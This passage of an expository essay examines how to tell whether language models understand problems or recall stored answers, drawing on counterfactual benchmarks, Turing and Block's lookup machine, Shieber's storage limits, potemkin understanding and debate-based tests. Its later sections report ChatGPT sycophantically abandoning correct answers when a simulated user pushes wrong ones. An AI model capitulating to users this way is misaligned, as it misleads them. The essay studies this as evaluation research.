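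Unfamiliar names might make a passage harder to read, even for a model that isn't relying on memory. The benchmark partly controls for this by including questions whose answers stay the same in the invented version. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, each of the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. On those whose answers stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant loss. Harder reading alone would not easily explain that difference. The maximum drop of 15.7 points came from one small model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, on one type of question.

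However, the effect is not specific to reasoning. All nine models also did worse when they only had to find a changed detail in the passage and report it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, lost 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on the reasoning questions. The models may do worse because a model that misreads a passage about the real Apollo programme can still answer from what it already knows, but can't do so when the programme is invented.

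A chain of thought did not remove the effect. On reasoning questions, the version of Olmo 3 7B that writes one outscored the version that does not by 15.0 points for real passages, but by only 12.6 points for invented ones. Mixing real and invented details seemed to cause a separate problem. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. Mixed passages may lower accuracy because they contradict the model's training data about people and places that are still recognisable.

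When the models failed reasoning questions about invented passages, they gave the real-world answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, so they were probably not ignoring the passage and reciting facts. This does not show how they answered the original questions, because a model could recall a fact about the real Apollo programme and still work out the corresponding fact about an invented one. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real passages and 92.3% on the invented ones, so it could evidently answer most of the questions without already knowing the answers. It may still have recalled the answers it did know.

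### Unpublished calculations

Examiners can further reduce the chance of a stored answer by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a published calculation about a five-dimensional black hole to four dimensions, and even a co-author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it.

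GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each model had only one run, so the small differences mean little. On the black-hole problem, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas from the five-dimensional paper that do not hold in four dimensions. Both had web access and may have copied the formulas rather than recalled them, but in both cases they followed a known solution when the problem needed a new one.

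Some of the experts had used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked. But when several of Astra's answers did not match the official ones, the experts rechecked their own solutions, found errors and accepted Astra's answers. This is some evidence against a leak, because a model that had memorised a leaked solution would have reproduced its errors.

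The same experiment suggests that the models remember a great deal of physics. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, yet the models did almost as well without web access. According to Chandra and colleagues, a person could not understand the notation in one problem without looking up the relevant paper. The models seem to have recalled methods and formulas from the literature and used them to derive new answers. Physicists work the same way, but they usually have to look up more of the formulas.

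*PHYRD* (2026) separates these abilities more explicitly, with 63 problems that require a model to derive a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions behind such a result. Changing the conditions can alter which steps are valid, so these problems test more than whether a model can substitute new numbers into a template.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist, whereas an unpublished answer might still have leaked. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies, roughly, that a wave can focus very strongly only for a short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the conjecture in every dimension. According to a Chinese news report,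 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean a day after the models found the proof. Lean checks every step by fixed logical rules, so a text that merely resembles a proof will not pass.

The conjecture was one of many successes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63% of these as full solutions, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. The thousands of problems without a result do not make the successes any more likely to be recall, because failing to prove one theorem does not mean that a proof of another was in the training data. They do help predict how well the model would do on the next open problem.

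Even a new proof can include remembered parts. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that a passage in a different OpenAI proof closely resembles one in a ten-year-old paper that OpenAI did not cite, and infers that the paper was in the training data. If so, OpenAI should have cited it, but recalling a passage from an earlier paper is very different from recalling the solution to an open problem.

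These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat stored answers, but they are much less informative about any particular benchmark answer. A model that can prove a theorem might still recite the answer to Betty's problem, just as capable models gave the usual solutions to the altered riddles. The working conditions also differ. In the physics experiment, the models could write and run programs and had up to eight hours for most problems, whereas a benchmark answer may come from one short reply.

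### Looking for recall inside the model

Some researchers have tried to tell reasoning from recall by looking at a model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2025 Hong and colleagues reported that prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for memory can be separated along a single direction in that space. If that direction tracked how a model reached its answers, an examiner could measure activations along it without changing the question.

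Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, examined the idea in August 2026 using Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose layers each produce 1,024 numbers. The test used 200 maths problems as examples of reasoning and 200 trivia questions as examples of factual recall. A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations for one group from the average for the other:

d = (average for maths) − (average for trivia)

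A new prompt with activations h then gets the score

s = (h − μ) · d / |d|

where μ is the average over the prompts used to find the direction. A high score means that the prompt is on the maths side. In the best layer, this single score sorted 99.75% of the prompts correctly, as well as a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers.

But a program that used only the words in the prompts, with no access to the model, sorted 96% correctly. Maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and the direction may largely reflect that. The direction also changed when the model was trained further on maths problems. The new direction's cosine similarity with the original averaged only 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The two groups were still almost perfectly separable, but an examiner would have to find the direction again after each round of training.

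A more basic problem is that the labels describe the type of question, not how the model answered it. Some of the "reasoning" examples come from GSM8K, so they count as reasoning even if the model has memorised the answers. Nabi also took the measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. To find a direction that distinguishes recall from derivation, researchers would need cases where a model recalls the answer to a question and cases where it derives it. For a commercial model, they could not label those cases without already knowing whether the model had recalled or derived each answer, which is what they want to measure.

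## Why a conversation might separate understanding from recall

Researchers cannot yet tell from a model's internal activity whether it recalled an answer or worked it out. Teachers can't look inside their students either, so when they are unsure they ask another question. Alan Turing had this practice in mind when he proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) pointed out that examiners already play this game, without the second contestant, when they hold a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether somebody really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

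Turing imagined part of such an examination. The candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When asked, the candidate agrees that Mr Pickwick, a Dickens character, is in a way a reminder of Christmas, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

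The examiner picks "winter's" because it gets round the objection to "spring", so the candidate has to find a new reason. A student might have memorised a commentary on the poem's metre, but the commentary would hardly cover Mr Pickwick. Turing was replying to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine could signal feelings artificially by "an easy contrivance". Turing took this to mean something like a recording of a sonnet that switches on at the right moment, and he doubted that Jefferson would say it of a machine that could keep up answers like these. (Turing's paper is now all over the web, so a language model could well give the Pickwick answer from memory. An examiner today would need a different poem.)

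Before computers existed, Descartes thought that no mere machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

### How fast conversations multiply

A model can pass a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions with 1,000 stored answers. In a conversation, the next question depends on the last reply, so the number of possible paths multiplies at every turn. With 20 reasonable follow-ups at each point, a ten-turn conversation can take 20¹⁰ paths, or about 10 trillion. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives a larger estimate for an hour of unrestricted conversation. He takes the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible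 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Such totals overstate what a model would have to store, because many conversations differ in ways that don't matter. If an examiner asking about Betty's wallet can choose any of 100 values for the price, her savings, her parents' gift and the multiple of that gift her grandparents give, there are 100 million combinations, but a single stored template handles them all. Memorisation becomes difficult when the follow-ups require many different kinds of step, and the number of questions is a poor guide to how many kinds they require.

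One advantage of a conversation is that the examiner can choose a question after hearing the model's reply, whereas the writer of a test with altered questions, such as VarBench, has to choose the changes beforehand. If the model explains that Betty will have 95 dollars, the examiner can ask how much her parents would have needed to give for her to have exactly enough. The answer is one third of 50, about 16.67 dollars, because every dollar from her parents brings two more from her grandparents.

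### How much a follow-up is worth

A reply is evidence of understanding to the extent that it is more probable if the model understands than if it recalls. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | understanding) / P(reply | recall)

Suppose an examiner thinks a model is equally likely to understand a problem or to rely on recall, and asks it a standard benchmark question. A model that understands the problem answers correctly with probability 0.95. One that relies on recall does so with probability 0.90, because the question appears throughout its training data. The examiner then asks a follow-up, which the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if it understands the problem and 0.3 if it relies on recall.

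| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the latest reply | Odds | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct first answer | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Correct first answer, follow-up passed | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 3.17 | 0.76 |
| Correct first answer, follow-up failed | 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The correct first answer provides almost no evidence, because both kinds of model were likely to give it. The follow-up provides much stronger evidence. Failing it changes the odds by a factor of seven and passing it by a factor of three, so in this example the examiner learns more from a failure. That holds only if a model that understands rarely fails. When the follow-up is a challenge, such a model may fail because it capitulates, giving up an answer it could still derive.

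These probabilities are invented, and the 0.3 is the hardest to estimate. An examiner could estimate it by training a small model to recite the benchmark and then asking it the follow-ups, though a large commercial model might well recall things differently. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking recall nine times as likely as understanding would put the probability of understanding at only 0.26 after the same two successes.

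Each follow-up passed multiplies the odds that the model understands by three only if the passes are independent of each other, given whether the model understands or recalls. The probability would then be 0.90 after two passes and above 0.99 after five. But suppose that both follow-ups just change Betty's numbers. A model that passed the first because it had the right template will probably pass the second for the same reason. If its chance of passing again is now 0.8, against 0.95 for a model that understands, the likelihood ratio of the second pass is only 1.19, and the probability rises from 0.76 to 0.79. In the extreme case, where a model that passes one follow-up is certain to pass the rest, twenty passes provide no more evidence than one.

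A narrow line of questioning is also hard for outsiders to detect. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on a topic that the machine handles well. The transcript may look impressive, but it doesn't show how the questioner chose the questions or which ones they avoided. Shieber concludes that the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions yourself. That is a little strong, since an examiner can publish a rule for choosing follow-ups before the test begins, but the risk of cooking is a good reason to be wary of selected transcripts.

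### A machine with every conversation on file

Even varied questions would not expose a machine that had a stored reply to everything. Block describes how one might work. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour, provided at least one party talks sense. When an interrogator types a first sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with A, B, C. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

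Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. He concludes from examples like this that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

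Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, and philosophers still use the example. In Pruss's (2024) version, the machine's list contains whatever a woman called Alice would say at each point in any interrogation lasting a couple of hours. The argument requires only that these answers exist and that the list is finite, so nobody needs to know what the answers are. Pruss grants that the memory would have to be larger than the universe but says this is irrelevant.

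In the probability example, Block's machine passes every follow-up with probability 1. It does at least as well as a model that understands, so successful replies can't make an examiner think they are less likely to be talking to the machine. To rule it out, examiners need some other reason to think it improbable from the start.

### Why the machine would not fit

Shieber uses physics to argue that a lookup table could not sustain a long conversation. The table has to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so limiting its size limits the length it can cover. He divides the observable universe into the smallest volumes that could hold a bit of information and gets at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up generously to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 670, which is roughly how many bits of conversation a table that size could cover. English carries roughly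 one bit of information per character, or five per word, so the table would cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of conversation at 200 words a minute.

The estimate hardly depends on the details. If it were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would last for about 800 words, still less than a five-minute conversation. Later, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, put the calculation in a form that amounts to

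t = log₂(C) / 16.7

where C is the machine's capacity in bits, t is the time in seconds, and 16.7 is the number of bits per second in ordinary speech. Doubling the memory adds one bit to the logarithm, which buys 0.06 seconds of conversation. These are some of the results:

| Machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| A table the size of the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, but signals must have time to cross the machine | About 27 seconds |
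| One mile in radius, at the highest conceivable density | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

For comparison, a language model with a trillion 16-bit weights would hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Used purely as a lookup table, it could cover 2.6 seconds of unrestricted conversation, or about nine words.

A machine might still get lucky with the questions an examiner asks. Shieber therefore borrows the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier tests a claim by setting random challenges. Suppose somebody claims to know that two complicated networks differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks which network it was. If the structures are the same, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Shieber argues that the Turing test works similarly,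 because a machine cannot predict what the interrogator will ask. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling more than 75% of a random sample of k conversations is below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100.

Block had anticipated the complaint about the table's size. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if nobody could build one. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers this speculation with newer physics, which limits the information in any region by its surface area, however finely its matter divides. He concedes Block's main point that passing a Turing test does not logically entail intelligence. He claims only that the chance of an unintelligent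 system passing is too small to matter in practice.

This answer is good enough for an examiner testing an actual model, because a model that fits in a data centre isn't a complete table of conversations. Turing may have had the same reply in mind. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* cites Jack Copeland, who reads a 1952 radio broadcast as Turing appealing to the practical limits of storage. The paper contrasts this with readings that treat the test as mere inductive evidence.

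### General templates

The argument from size rules out a machine that stores a separate reply for every conversation, but not one that stores general patterns and fills in the details. Block's example of such a program is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, which takes about 200 lines of code. The program looks for keywords and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if a user types that their father is afraid of everybody, the program may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. If it finds no keyword, it can return to something the user said earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

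The program rarely fooled anyone who set out to test it. Block suggested, however, that combining a small number of stored conversations with such tricks might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. He expected the tricks to delay the explosion in storage but not prevent it. A language model could have learned far more patterns, and far more flexible ones, from its training text.

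Shieber's calculation also assumes that the interrogator may ask about anything at all. An examiner who talks only about Betty's wallet gives up most of that advantage, and has to get it back by changing what the model needs to do:

| Follow-up | Answer | Is the original template enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents give 12 dollars instead of 15 | She needs 14 dollars | Yes |
| What would her parents have to give for her to have exactly enough? | About 16.67 dollars | No, the model has to work backwards |
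| After her parents' 15 dollars, her grandparents match all the money she has | She has 130 dollars, 30 more than she needs | No, the second gift now depends on her savings |
| Would it matter if her grandparents gave first? | Yes, she would then have 115 dollars | No, the model has to see that the order now matters |

In the original problem the order of the gifts made no difference, so a model that has only learned that order is irrelevant in savings problems will get the last question wrong. The model may also have a template for working backwards and another for matched gifts. A sceptic can always explain another correct answer by proposing another template, but each addition makes the explanation more complicated, and the templates also have to combine correctly in problems the model has never seen. A system that can do all this reliably is hard to distinguish from one that derives its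 answers, and at some point the disagreement may be only about whether to call this understanding.

Ye and colleagues' small network solved problems whose templates were not in its training data, so this can happen in practice. An examiner talking to a commercial model can't be sure that a question is new to it, but can vary the kind of step from one follow-up to the next. Interview experiments built on benchmark questions do this to different degrees.

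### Whether behaviour can establish understanding

Shieber illustrates the philosophical disagreement with two comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a cold. Because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, somebody can cough, stay in bed and complain without being ill. Others think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent.

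Block belongs to the first group and is looking for a certain "richness" of information processing. He admits he cannot say much about what this richness is, but thinks he can recognise a machine that lacks it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett belongs to the second group and considered Turing's test strong enough as a test of thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, goes further and argues that even for Block's lookup machine, linguistic behaviour matters rather than the nature of the internal processes.

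James Moor takes a position in between. He treats passing the test as evidence of intelligence that later findings can overturn. In an exchange that Shieber recounts, Stalker objected that a computational procedure explained the machine's success better. But a machine that reasons also follows a computational procedure, so the two explanations hardly compete. It is more useful to ask which procedure the machine follows. To use a likelihood ratio, the examiner must at least say what they would expect from each candidate procedure.

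The same positions recur in debates about language models. Strohmaier and colleagues hold that because models learned to predict words, they do not really calculate, and on that view no reply could show otherwise. Beckmann and Queloz look for evidence of understanding in a model's internal mechanisms, an approach that draws more on Block than on Turing. Some writers would combine such evidence with adversarial questions, because they think ordinary benchmarks poorly predict how a model will do on other tasks. A more pragmatic view is that whether people think a model is intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, because this belief determines how far they trust the model.

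Some of this disagreement goes away once it is clear whether the examiner is asking about an ability or a cause. Understanding in the working sense is an ability, like fluency in Italian, so a long and varied enough conversation is direct evidence of it. Whether the model recalled its first answer is a question about a hidden cause, like the germ behind an illness. A model that recited 5 for Betty's problem might still answer every follow-up by reasoning. The conversation would then show that the model could have worked out the 5, but not whether it had done so the first time.

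### Misunderstandings that no person would have

Examiners still have to decide which follow-ups to ask, and they naturally choose ones that would expose a confused student. Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal account of when this can go wrong. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function

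f : X → {0, 1}

that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ the set that language models can have. A keystone contains just enough texts to separate f* from every other interpretation in Fₕ.

A keystone is a set of texts that a person could interpret correctly only by understanding the concept being tested. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if its interpretation matches the correct one, f*, on every text in a keystone but differs from it on some other text. Each text where the two differ is called a potemkin.

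A simplified version of the haiku example shows how this can happen. Suppose people can misunderstand haiku in only two ways, by thinking the lines have five, eight and five syllables or by thinking a haiku must be about nature. Suppose also that a model follows the correct rule, except that it rejects any poem containing "Tuesday".

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a printer | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a frog on Tuesday |
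|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| Human error: 5-8-5 | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Human error: must be about nature | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Model's error: no "Tuesday" | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The printer poem is a keystone by itself, because anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way gets it wrong. No sensible teacher would ask about Tuesday. But the model gets the poem right and still misunderstands the concept.

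Keystones are valid tests for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in exactly the same ways (Fₗ = Fₕ), but that condition is stricter than necessary. It would be enough if people could have every misunderstanding that models can have, even if people also had others. A single case of potemkin understanding therefore proves that the keystone used is not a valid test for models in general. An oral examination has the same weakness if the examiner asks only what they would ask a person.

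The framework also assumes that a model interprets each concept in one fixed way. A model that calls a poem a haiku in one conversation but not in the next does not fully fit the definition, which is one reason the study also measured consistency.

### What the potemkin tests found

The main experiment used definitions of concepts as its basic test of understanding, on the reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku can also recognise and write one. It covered 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

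The models' failure rates varied widely around averages of 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for generating and editing them. Only the classification rates are doubled, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation or editing tasks on psychological biases. Each model produced only one example per concept, so its generation rate in any one subject is based on about a dozen responses or fewer.

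Some test items are also weaker evidence of misunderstanding than others. For the classification task on biases, psychologists judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and the majority view of three psychologists became the correct answer. Most of the models had their highest classification failure rates on this task, between 0.62 and 0.82, but some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous posts. In game theory, some prompts added requirements that had little to do with the concept, such as making every number in a table of payoffs different. Taken literally, that requirement is impossible for symmetric games, because both players receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. This problem affects only one of the 32 concepts, so it cannot explain the overall result.

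*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human baseline and for doubling the failure rates, which makes them look larger. The first criticism is more serious, because the whole argument depends on what a person who can define a concept would be able to do, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. Their examples of mistakes that people would be unlikely to make are convincing for rhymes but less convincing for elaborate payoff tables. The criticism of the doubling is fair about the presentation, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled.

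A definition alone may be too easy a keystone, since few teachers would rely on it, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated harder ones that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They then checked whether the models that passed could get ten further classifications right. Adding questions improved the results only modestly. An examiner should expect this if follow-ups of the same type share a weakness, although ten out of ten is also a strict standard for a model that makes occasional slips.

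### Models that disagree with themselves

The second procedure needs no human graders. The researchers gave a model a question from MMLU, and if it answered correctly, they had it write five related questions and answer those. They also had it write a version of each answer with a subtle error. They then asked the same model to grade the answers, and counted a potemkin whenever it marked an original answer wrong or an altered one correct.

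In one case, a Claude model correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then made up a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

Across nine models, the rescaled potemkin rate was 0.62, which corresponds to a mismatch in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the procedure would miss cases where a model gives a wrong answer as correct and then accepts it. But the rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding. A mismatch could also come from a calculation slip, an ambiguous question written by the model, or a "subtle error" that leaves the answer correct.

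A related test measured incoherence more directly. Each model produced five examples and five non-examples of every concept, and then, in a separate query, said whether each one was an example. Here too a score of 1 means no better than chance:

| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate from self-grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
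| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| All nine models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That conclusion fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before answering, hardly ever contradicted themselves about their own examples. Their high rates in the other column need a different explanation. Perhaps spotting a subtle error in an answer is harder than recognising a slant rhyme. The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini also suggests that rates of incoherence, at least, could be very different in the models of late 2026.

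Because the test used separate queries, the model judged its example without seeing that it had written it, so it had no earlier statement to stand by or take back. In a conversation, the model's previous answers stay in its context. It can use a correct definition to repair a bad example, and an examiner can point to a contradiction and ask it to choose between the two statements.

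## Challenging a correct answer in debate

When a model contradicts itself, an examiner can keep questioning it until it is clear which statement it will maintain. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Dialectical language model evaluation*, did this by hand with two versions of ChatGPT and with Google's Bard, asking about everyday spatial matters such as whether a larger circle fits inside a smaller one. They wanted to find failures and map the limits of what the models could do, not to produce a score. They gave failures more weight than successes because the models had probably trained on many existing test questions.

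In one dialogue, the examiners wrote that a book couldn't stand upright in a bookcase because it was too small, and asked what "it" referred to. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT said the book, because the book was the subject of the sentence. It then correctly answered that pronouns don't always refer to the subject. When the examiners suggested that a book would fail to fit only if it was too big, ChatGPT agreed. They then repeated the original question in the same conversation, and ChatGPT again said the book. If they had stopped one question earlier, they might have concluded that ChatGPT had understood its mistake.

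In another dialogue, ChatGPT began with a mostly reasonable description of a linked metal chain. After several confused answers, it said that a ship's anchor chain is a continuous loop, attached to the ship at one end and to the anchor at the other. A loop has no ends, so the follow-up revealed a confusion that had not been apparent in the first answer.

This method can show that a model fails, but not how often. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo chose each question after reading the previous reply and looked for variations that would make the model fail, so the share of wrong answers partly reflects their skill as examiners. The models could also answer differently in a new session, which made the dialogues hard to repeat. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo suggested automating the procedure with a stored tree of questions, but expected the replies to be very difficult to anticipate.

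### The Clever Hans effect

In the bookcase dialogue, the examiners more or less gave ChatGPT the answer, and it agreed. They did so openly, but an examiner can also give an answer away without noticing. Psychologists call success that comes from such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous in the early 20th century for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Scientists found that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture and face grew tenser as the taps approached the right number. He did much worse when the questioner didn't know the answer.

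In a typed conversation, an examiner's wording can reveal whether an answer is right, as a facial expression can in person. Suppose an examiner knows that Betty needs 5 dollars and asks "Are you sure?" only when the model gives a different number. The model could then improve its score by changing its answer whenever the examiner asks that question.

To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues designed a debate in which the model's opponent doesn't know the right answer and starts from a wrong solution. The two have to agree on an answer. The researchers reasoned that a model that understands the problem should be able to defend its solution, while one that got the answer by imitating similar problems should struggle to say what is wrong with the alternative.

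### How the debate test works

The researchers first asked ChatGPT the benchmark questions and kept the ones it answered correctly, which left 464 of 600 GSM8K problems. They then had ChatGPT write a wrong solution to each remaining question. If a question had a fixed set of possible answers, they gave ChatGPT a wrong one as a "hint" and let it work backwards to a justification. They asked for an incorrect solution without a hint when the answer could be any number.

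A second copy of ChatGPT then played a user who believed the wrong solution. The researchers told both copies to discuss the question and decide on the correct answer together. Each stated its solution, and they argued for two more rounds, by which time more than 95% of the conversations had settled. The researchers ran every debate twice, once with the tested model speaking first and once with the user speaking first, partly because the simulated user sometimes conceded at once, which made the test useless.

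Finally, ChatGPT summarised each conversation and reported what answer, if any, the two sides had agreed on. A debate counted as a failure only if they agreed on a wrong answer, so the model passed if they still disagreed at the end.

Besides GSM8K, the benchmarks included PrOntoQA, which tests formal logic, and StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need some common sense. The researchers ran the experiments in April and May 2023 and also tested GPT-4 on a smaller sample. These are the failure rates:

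| Benchmark | ChatGPT, model first | ChatGPT, user first | ChatGPT, both orders | ChatGPT, at least one order | GPT-4, at least one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0% | 12.3% | 6.7% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 37.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 79.2% | 19.0% |
| StrategyQA | 19.5% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 8.7% |

In some StrategyQA debates, the two sides ended up agreeing that the answer depends on the circumstances. Wang and colleagues counted these debates as passes because most of the questions they checked had no definite answer. Counting them as failures would have raised ChatGPT's failure rate from 22.8% to 50.2%.

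### How ChatGPT lost

ChatGPT abandoned correct answers in response to some absurd arguments. In one GSM8K problem, Greta bakes a dozen brownies, brings home half a dozen from an office party, and finds four dozen more at a surprise party, where people eat one and a half dozen. She has 12 + 6 + 48 − 18 = 48 left. The simulated user first answered 60, and ChatGPT gave the correct calculation. The user then objected that the question was about individual brownies, that 66 brownies equalled 660 individual ones, and that Greta therefore had 480 left. ChatGPT apologised for its mistake and agreed, although Greta had only 66 brownies before anyone ate any.

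Wang and colleagues read 30 of the failed GSM8K debates. In half of them, as in Greta's, ChatGPT gave in, usually apologising and repeating the user's claims.

In another 30%, ChatGPT argued back but missed the point. In one problem, Carly makes ten treats for her class, and the number of brownies is two fewer than three times the number of cupcakes. ChatGPT had correctly answered that she made 3 cupcakes. The user proposed 6 cupcakes and 12 brownies. ChatGPT pointed out that this came to 18 treats, not 10, but then concluded that she had made 6 cupcakes.

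In the remaining 20%, ChatGPT misunderstood the user. In a problem about television sales, ChatGPT's answer was 25, which was correct, and the user's was 15. ChatGPT told the user that three-eighths of 40 is 15, "not 25", as if the user had said it was 25, and changed its own answer to 15.

In the cupcake and television debates, ChatGPT tried to check the user's solution but couldn't connect the steps. These debates are better evidence of poor understanding than the brownie debate, because a merely sycophantic model could have agreed at once.

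### What a lost debate is evidence of

The most quoted failure rates count a question as failed if ChatGPT lost the debate either when it spoke first or when the user did. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model can be relied on to hold its position, but it gives the model two chances to fail. On GSM8K, ChatGPT lost 36.0% of debates when it spoke first and 12.3% when the user did, an average of 24.1%. The quoted rate of 41.6% is the share of questions on which it lost at least once.

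The overlap between losses in the two orders is more informative. If ChatGPT lost debates because it didn't understand particular questions, it should have tended to lose twice on the same ones. If the two outcomes were unrelated, it would have lost both debates on 0.360 × 0.123 = 4.4% of the GSM8K questions. It actually lost both on 6.7%. On PrOntoQA, it lost both on 21.8%, compared with the 23.9% expected if the outcomes were unrelated. So losing one debate about a question was a poor predictor of losing the other. Perhaps ChatGPT's understanding was equally shaky on all the questions, or perhaps the result depended mostly on how the conversation happened to go. Either way, a single lost debate is weak evidence about its understanding of that particular question.

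Wang and colleagues considered whether ChatGPT had been unsure of its answers from the start. They had it solve each problem nine more times, with some randomness, and looked at the GSM8K problems where all nine answers were right. It still failed to defend the correct answer in debate on 35.1% of them. This makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation on GSM8K, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT recalled or derived its answers, because it could also repeat a memorised answer nine times.

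Guessing is a more serious possibility on a task called Navigate, where ChatGPT had its worst result and failed on 95.9% of the questions. The model has to say whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, so there are only two possible answers. ChatGPT's accuracy was 58%. Suppose it knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed on the rest, getting half of those right. Then

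k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.58, so k = 0.16.

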